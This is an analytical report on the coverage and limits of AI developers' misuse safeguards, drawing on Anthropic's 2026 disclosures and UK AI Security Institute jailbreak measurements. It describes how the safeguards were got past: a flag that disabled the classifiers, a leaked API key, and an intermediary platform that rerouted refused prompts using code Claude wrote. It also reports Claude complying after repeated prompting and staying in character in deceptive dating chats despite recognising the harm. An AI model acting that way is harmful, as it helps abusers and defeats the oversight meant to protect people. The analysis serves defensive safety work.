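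By February, Anthropic was also giving less priority to offline monitoring, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. More offline monitoring would not have exposed this gap by itself, since the flag kept the traffic out of the review system. The company has since expanded offline monitoring to cover most internal use of its most capable models as agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls address a similar mistake, in which a setting meant for internal work unintentionally removes a safeguard.

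### The key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few people working for data-labelling vendors had found a weakness that gave them an API key, the credential a program uses to access a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking requests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model or reached customer data. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that biological misuse was unlikely and worries more that the contractors used the access for distillation, training another model on Mythos Preview's answers.

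Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but only after someone outside the company alerted it. Nearly all of the exposure occurred before Anthropic knew of the problem. The same was true of the flag on the contractors' traffic, over a much longer period. Anthropic's estimate that it can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days also counts from when it learns of a weakness, so it is a poor guide to how long a gap like this stays open.

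### Detection rate and coverage

A classifier's overall protection depends on how much misuse it detects and on how much traffic it processes. If *d* is its detection rate and *c* is the share of traffic it covers, then

share of misuse blocked = *d* × *c*.

A classifier that screens 95% of traffic and detects 99% of the misuse in it blocks 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of all misuse and lets 5.95% through. Of that 5.95%, 5 percentage points come from traffic that never reaches the classifier and 0.95 points come from misuse it fails to detect. Unscreened traffic therefore accounts for about 84% of the failures. The table compares two ways to improve the system.

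| Illustrative case | Detection rate | Coverage | Misuse unguarded | Due to the coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 95% | 5.95% | 5 points |
| Classifier misses a tenth as much | 99.9% | 95% | 5.10% | 5 points |
| Most of the gap closed | 99% | 99% | 1.99% | 1 point |

Reducing misses tenfold could take years of research and lowers the failure rate by less than one percentage point, while finding and closing most of the gap in coverage removes two-thirds of the failures. Most published tests of classifiers, including reward programmes and collections of recorded attacks, measure *d*.

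The contractors' traffic was probably a much smaller share of the total than the 5% in the example. One distillation campaign against Claude alone sent over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than the contractors sent in eleven months. But the calculation assumes that misuse is spread across traffic in the same way as everything else, and attackers look for weak points. If a share *g* of all misuse goes through the gap, then

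share of misuse unguarded = *g* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *d*).

When *g* is 5%, this gives the same 5.95%. If half of the misuse goes through the gap, 50.5% of it is unguarded, and if all of it does, the classifier's accuracy makes no difference. The people a developer worries about most have the strongest reason to search for the gap, so the average is most misleading about them.

A gap is also more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak of the same duration. Someone whose traffic bypasses the classifier gets full-quality answers every time, and a novice whose project takes dozens of questions can no longer be expected to get caught on one of them. In the contractors' case, obscurity offered some protection, because an attacker would have had to take the job before finding out that the classifiers were off.

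### Biologists who went around the classifiers

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which biologists used Claude despite controls meant to block users in regions the company does not serve. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, and it withholds their countries and institutions. All five projects could have served medicine or public health as well as weapons.

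| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the request for help with a grant application |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Confined the work to weaker Claude models, by Anthropic's account |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Did not block a grant application written with Opus 5 |
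| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Left the work largely unimpeded |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked the request in May 2026 and, as far as Anthropic could tell, every related exchange. The application described the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists and concealed their locations. The block therefore prevented the model from helping and gave investigators a lead. The classifier would have done neither on the contractors' platforms, where the flag had switched off blocking and logging.

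The platform's developers treated Claude's refusals as a problem for their customers and built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. It then routed biology prompts to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

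When Claude blocked a request, the platform's customers lost only the advantage Claude had over the next model. Even if Anthropic's classifiers cover all of its own traffic, a user can take a blocked request to another developer's model. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers and with governments, but this helps only if those developers also block the request.

The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the researcher's use of these models to its classifiers, which block such work on its more capable models. It does not say that the researcher tried and failed to use a more capable one, so its explanation is based on what the classifiers normally block. In February, Anthropic had listed both models under ASL-2, its lower level of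 protection, which includes refusal training but no real-time classifiers. Anthropic chose not to put classifiers on these models because it judged that they could contribute little to a catastrophe even if anyone could use them freely.

Anthropic thinks Claude's help in this case was mostly clerical, in data analysis and study design. Its earlier trial of bioweapons planning gives a rough idea of how much less a weaker model helps. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with an unguarded Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with an unguarded Opus 4 scored 63%. Sonnet 4 therefore raised scores by a little under half as much as Opus 4 did. The trial tested novices, and professional virologists may gain less from a weaker model because they already know most of what it can offer. Leaving only weaker models unguarded will also protect less as those models improve, unless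 Anthropic extends the classifiers to them.

In the other three cases, the content fell outside what the classifiers were built to block. In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The classifiers allowed the venom and toxin projects by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these researchers were studying new compounds. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

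These cases show the limits of a high detection rate, because *d* measures only the detection of harms that the developer has defined. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules. It relied on account evidence, such as location and institution, because the content alone was inconclusive.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work. It therefore considers trusted-user programmes, backed by stored data that investigators can examine, the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological capabilities. These programmes deliberately reduce the share of traffic that the classifiers cover and rely on vetting instead. This can be safer if the vetting is thorough, but the contractors' case shows how badly vetting can fail when a developer leaves it to others.

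The cases are also a selection of the most notable ones. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence that an attack enabled by Claude is imminent.

### The dispute over universal jailbreaks

The commentator thezvi has long objected to Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, and the August disclosures strengthened part of his case. He writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them entirely, without using a jailbreak. He objects to the error in the contractors' traffic, and also to how long such errors often last and how large they become.

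thezvi also points to other failures that went unnoticed. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data did not work for several generations of models. In a set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review. Neither failure involved a misuse classifier, but both suggest that the company is slow to notice when a safeguard has stopped working.

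He also disagrees with Anthropic about how much help an attacker needs. A weapons project may be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case a single conversation could help a great deal. Anthropic still expects sustained help to matter far more, but acknowledges that it is less confident in its protection if short conversations are enough.

Anthropic says that universal jailbreaks are widely known for most AI models without misuse classifiers, so an attacker could fairly easily get sustained help from them. Its jailbreak reward programme has averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025. But thezvi observes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even the Institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find. Jailbreak testing would not have revealed the gap in classifier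 coverage for contractors, because the classifiers were running on the testers' traffic.

Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other, similar problems it does not know about, and its critic thezvi agrees that this is the right worry. He also credits the company for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the Risk Reports but has not done so, and thezvi thinks it should request one for the next report.

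Anthropic says it published the failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether other companies' classifiers cover all the traffic they should.

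## Harms outside the chosen domains

AI developers forbid many uses that their jailbreak-resistant classifiers do not cover. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported such a classifier for fraud, surveillance or propaganda. To protect against these harms, developers rely on the model's refusals, general moderation models, and investigations that end in a ban, usually after the user has received help. In 2025, government testers needed about five hours to jailbreak a model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful content.

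Conventional weapons were outside the chosen domains until recently and are now partly covered. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had launched classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development, after finding groups that had used Claude to write software for missiles and drones. It gave no flag rate or test result for these classifiers.

### Refusals, moderation and bans

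Refusal training acts while the model is answering, and it works well against plainly worded harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. By then the test was too easy to distinguish successive models, and Anthropic added harder ones for Opus 4.6.

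The rate doesn't always improve as models become more capable. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a rate of 97.84% for that model, 1.4 percentage points below the less capable Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on about 2.2% of harmful requests, roughly ten times the failure rate of Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed some of the test categories between models, so part of the gap may come from different questions.

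Refusals also produce false positives. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, mostly in chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The commentary calls this acceptable, partly because users can usually talk Claude out of a mistaken refusal. They can't do that with a classifier's block. But Claude's willingness to reconsider also helps dishonest users, and some of the people Anthropic later banned had simply kept asking after a refusal.

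How well refusals work also depends on where the model is running. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 notes that safety instructions in the chat site's system prompt (the standing text that precedes each conversation) made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. People who automate an operation generally use the API. Models may also refuse less reliably when they operate a computer than when they answer a question. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some computer-use tests, where they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

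Like misuse classifiers, general moderation models run before or during the answer, but they look for many kinds of harm at once. Majhi and colleagues describe systems such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, which check each prompt before it reaches the main model. This kind of check typically adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds of delay.

Covering many kinds of harm doesn't make a moderation model resistant to jailbreaks. The researchers' own three-stage filter had an F1 score of 0.573 on attacks from sources absent from its training data. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. About 97% of the prompts in that test were attacks, so precision must have been close to 1, and the score implies that the filter caught only about 40% of the attacks. Commercial moderation models may do better or worse.

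Offline monitoring happens after Claude has answered, but it can draw on many conversations and on account details, which can help detect harms that no single exchange reveals. It can still come early enough to help, because people often use Claude to plan a propaganda campaign and write its material before they publish anything. A social media company usually finds the same campaign once the posts are circulating. When Anthropic confirms an operation, it bans the accounts, shares what it knows with other companies or governments, and builds detectors for the operation's patterns of behavior in case the same people return.

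### Five hours and ten minutes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute found one for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while breaking those of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method.

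The Institute often found safeguards much easier to break outside biology, even on the same model. Davies (2025), one of its researchers, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking them took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

The 10-minute results suggest that harmful biology content is not inherently harder to extract from a model than other harmful content. In Davies's comparison, it took no longer to extract from the weaker of the two models. The Institute attributes the improvement in biology to extra layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for jailbreaks. Some of these layers cover only one kind of request. How much of the gap is due to the classifiers rather than the other layers can't be determined from the published times.

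The Institute also suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend without interfering with legitimate work. If so, a fraud classifier might only partly close the gap.

These times come from a few tests that skilled people ran before Anthropic redesigned its classifiers, so the ratio for current models could be quite different. The Institute also warns that a model's compliance is not the same as risk, because an answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. This warning matters less for propaganda or scam messages, which almost anyone can judge and use immediately.

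More capable models were not reliably more robust to attack. Across the models in a public competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Even as models improve, they will probably remain less robust in subjects that receive less of that effort.

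### What the banned accounts had already done

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists eight of the cases outside biology.

| Operation | What Claude did before the ban | How the safeguards performed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service | Did most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards | The ban ended the design work but did not affect the installed platform |
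| Chinese police and security offices | Reported on dissidents and named ten private citizens as targets for "control" | Claude refused one request but complied after further prompting |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Built tools to identify people online, including a malicious browser extension | Claude refused explicit profiling, but the safeguards let through many requests for software |
| Network of fake dating apps | Ran over 4,700 invented personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Claude stayed in character in nearly all sampled exchanges |
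| Fake news network traced to a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 websites | Anthropic removed the account before the network found a real audience |
| Weapons group in northern Yemen | Helped write guidance software for a rocket, which the group test-fired | The safeguards blocked many requests but not all |
| Russian freelance drone team | Wrote and tested software for attack drones that could choose human targets | The team had already loaded code onto hardware |
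| French-speaking political hacker | Helped break into at least 14 organisations | The hacker worked for a month on stolen access keys |

Refusals were most reliable when the request sounded harmful. Claude refused to help a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic name real people as militants to provoke action against them. It also declined covert interrogation work for a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a third actor, who was building malware to use against Iranians, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller pieces.

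The same operations still got a great deal of help from Claude. The radio station's managers used it to score staff for dismissal and to write contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, they gave it a neutral name and continued. In the Syrian case, Claude drafted recruitment messages in the local dialect for someone who spoke no Arabic, and translated the replies as they arrived.

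The Yemeni group's work on conventional weapons included a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres. Its rocket test seems to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But before the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit with Claude's help that runs without Claude, so it could keep using the toolkit afterwards.

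The Malian case is worse in this respect because the platform was already in use. A single consultant built it and had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The platform runs on local models in the agency's facilities, so the ban mainly prevented improvements. An earlier block might have delayed the platform or made it more expensive.

Bans worked better against propaganda. The fake news network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people engaged with them. Anthropic also found little real engagement in most of its influence cases, except where the operation already controlled a way to reach people, such as a radio or television station.

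Anthropic had help finding some of these operations. Outside investigators pointed it to the radio station, and OpenAI alerted it to a Kenyan account that was writing political posts in batches of 50 to imitate ordinary citizens. Traffic sent with stolen keys, like the hacker's, appears to come from a legitimate customer. Because these cases were selected, they can't show how often the safeguards fail.

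Only one of the misuse cases, which was about distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. In its discussion of cyberattacks, Anthropic credits the additional safeguards on those models. The evidence for this is thin because Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and only approved users had access to the Mythos models.

### What a new domain requires

Anthropic's nuclear classifier illustrates the work involved in adding a domain. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company developed it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, after the two had worked together for more than a year on the safe use of Claude in top-secret settings. The agency told Anthropic how to distinguish a question about reactors from an attempt to design a weapon, which few people outside government could have done.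 According to TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke*, the classifier was 96% accurate in tests.

Whether 96% is good enough depends on how much ordinary traffic resembles the forbidden kind. Roughly,

flag rate of a domain = share of traffic near the subject × false-positive rate within that share.

Suppose that one exchange in a thousand concerns nuclear science and that the classifier wrongly flags 4% of those exchanges. The domain would add 0.004 percentage points to the overall flag rate. If 5% of traffic consisted of marketing, role-play and other writing that resembles a scam, the same error rate would add 0.2 percentage points, four times the flag rate of Anthropic's CBRN system in shadow deployment. The 4% is an assumption, because accuracy also counts missed threats and so doesn't give the false-positive rate.

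Fraud and propaganda are also harder to define than chemical weapons. The constitution for chemical weapons could start from the list of chemicals in an international treaty. No comparable list exists for deception, because the same text may be honest or dishonest depending on who publishes it and why. The Kenyan account used the same template for political posts and shop promotions. The dating apps' instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. To block these apps, a classifier that processed only the exchange would have had to block ordinary companion chatbots too.

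Surveillance software that intercepts calls may be lawful with a court order and abusive without one, although an instruction to remove the warrant check is a strong warning sign. Misuse in procurement can be even harder to detect. A Moscow buyer used Claude to route goods around European trade controls, and Anthropic notes that each request for a quote or a supplier looked mundane, even though the buyer's internal briefings described the purpose openly. A safeguard can connect the requests to that purpose only if it has the whole account history.

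Testers also need a way to decide whether an attack has succeeded. For biology and chemistry, they can compare an answer with a helpful-only model's detailed answer. A persuasive scam message has no fixed list of technical points to count, and a short message may work better than a long one. Anthropic would need a different measure of success to run the same kind of reward programme for fraud.

The model's own ability to discuss a user's purpose may be more useful in such cases. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This can help with an ambiguous request, but a user can lie about the goal. The model may also recognise a harm without acting on it. In a few of the sampled dating conversations, it identified the harm in its written reasoning, including harm to users who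 had disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character.

### A budget for blocks

The 0.05% flag rate from Anthropic's shadow deployment can be used to estimate how many queries wider coverage would flag. If classifiers for ten domains each flagged queries at that rate, with no overlap, they would together flag 0.5%. That is more than the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals that Anthropic measured for its 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers and later worked to reduce. Eight domains would be enough to exceed that rise.

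| Domains at 0.05% each | Combined flag rate | Blocks in 10 million exchanges | Chance of a block in 200 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 25,000 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 50,000 | 63% |

The last column assumes that flags are independent, so clustering would lower it.

The 0.38% figure counts conversations and the 0.05% figure counts queries, so the flag rate for ten domains looks even higher when both are measured by conversation. If each conversation has five queries, classifiers that flag 0.5% of queries would affect between 0.5% and 2.5% of conversations, depending on how much the flags cluster. Overlap between domains would lower the total, since a fraud classifier and a cyberattack classifier might flag the same phishing email.

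Compute is less of a limit than it was. The probes use almost none, but each new domain sends more exchanges to the second stage, which uses much more. If ten domains each needed as much second-stage work as the CBRN system, the extra compute on Opus 4 traffic would rise from Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% to about 10%. That would still be less than half of the 23.7% that the 2025 system added. A single second-stage model that judged several subjects at once could reduce the extra compute further.

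These published figures suggest that the tighter limits are now false positives and the difficulty of writing rules that separate harm from ordinary work. However, Anthropic has not said that it leaves out fraud or propaganda for these reasons, and no developer has published the highest flag rate it would accept.

The calculation also treats all blocks as equally wasteful, but fraud is much more common than work on biological weapons. If one exchange in 5,000 belonged to a scam, and the classifier caught half of those while flagging 0.05% of all exchanges, one block in five would be correct, compared with at most one in 500 in the earlier weapons example. A company might reasonably accept more blocks when a larger share of them stop actual misuse.

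A wrong block may hurt the user more in domains such as fraud and propaganda than in cybersecurity. When a classifier wrongly flags a cybersecurity request, the system can fall back to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. Fallback would do little against fraud or propaganda, where the system would have to refuse flagged requests because a weaker model can probably write a convincing romance message or a slanted news story almost as well as the best one.

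### Which harms should get the blocks

Anthropic's decision to start with biological weapons reflects one view, that if only a few wrongful blocks are tolerable, they should be accepted to prevent catastrophic harms. A block inconveniences an innocent user about as much whatever the subject, but preventing a pandemic does far more good than preventing a scam. Society also has other defences against smaller harms. Banks can reverse payments, social networks can remove fake accounts, and Anthropic can ban an operator before the damage spreads.

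Blocks may also prevent less harm when other models can do the same task. The dating-app studio used several companies' models, and the Malian platform ran on local ones. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A scammer refused by Claude can therefore switch to another model and lose little, while someone planning a biological weapon may lose the help they need most.

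The best reply is that false positives in different domains tend to affect different users, so they don't really come out of one common budget. A false positive about propaganda blocks someone in marketing and leaves a virologist no worse off. The overall flag rate could therefore double without any existing group of users being blocked more often. Some of the harms are also large or irreversible. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, and banning the engineer does not help the people his platform identifies. The Yemeni group also came back to Claude after its failed test, which suggests it didn't consider the alternatives equally good.

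Developers choose domains by imagining how a catastrophe might happen, and they may overlook a route. A list based on known dangers will also tend to lag behind people looking for new ones. Wider coverage could help with these cases as well as with frequent harms. Anthropic, for example, described conventional weapons as a new category of misuse on its platform, and it announced the new classifiers alongside cases in which groups had already used Claude for missile and drone software.

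Those who favour a narrow scope can answer that no one can write a constitution for a danger no one has thought of. A classifier broad enough to catch it would have to block huge amounts of ordinary work, as Fable 5's first biology classifier did within a single field. General refusals and offline monitoring are better suited to unexpected harms because they don't depend on a fixed list, and classifiers can later be extended to cover what investigators find. The weapons cases followed roughly this course. This approach is sound for projects that develop over months and leave evidence, but it offers much less protection against one that causes a disaster on the first attempt, because investigators would find the evidence too late.

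Severity alone is therefore a poor guide to which domain classifiers should cover next. Missile guidance software is a good candidate because few people need it, a company can vet those who do, and experts can describe what to block. Blocking it would still be difficult, as the Yemeni group's attempts to hide the purpose of its software show. A blocking classifier is less suited to fraud and propaganda because the evidence is usually spread across an account's activity rather than contained in a single exchange. Faster monitoring would probably do more good in those domains. The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, so banning them a day sooner would have prevented roughly 170,000 messages.
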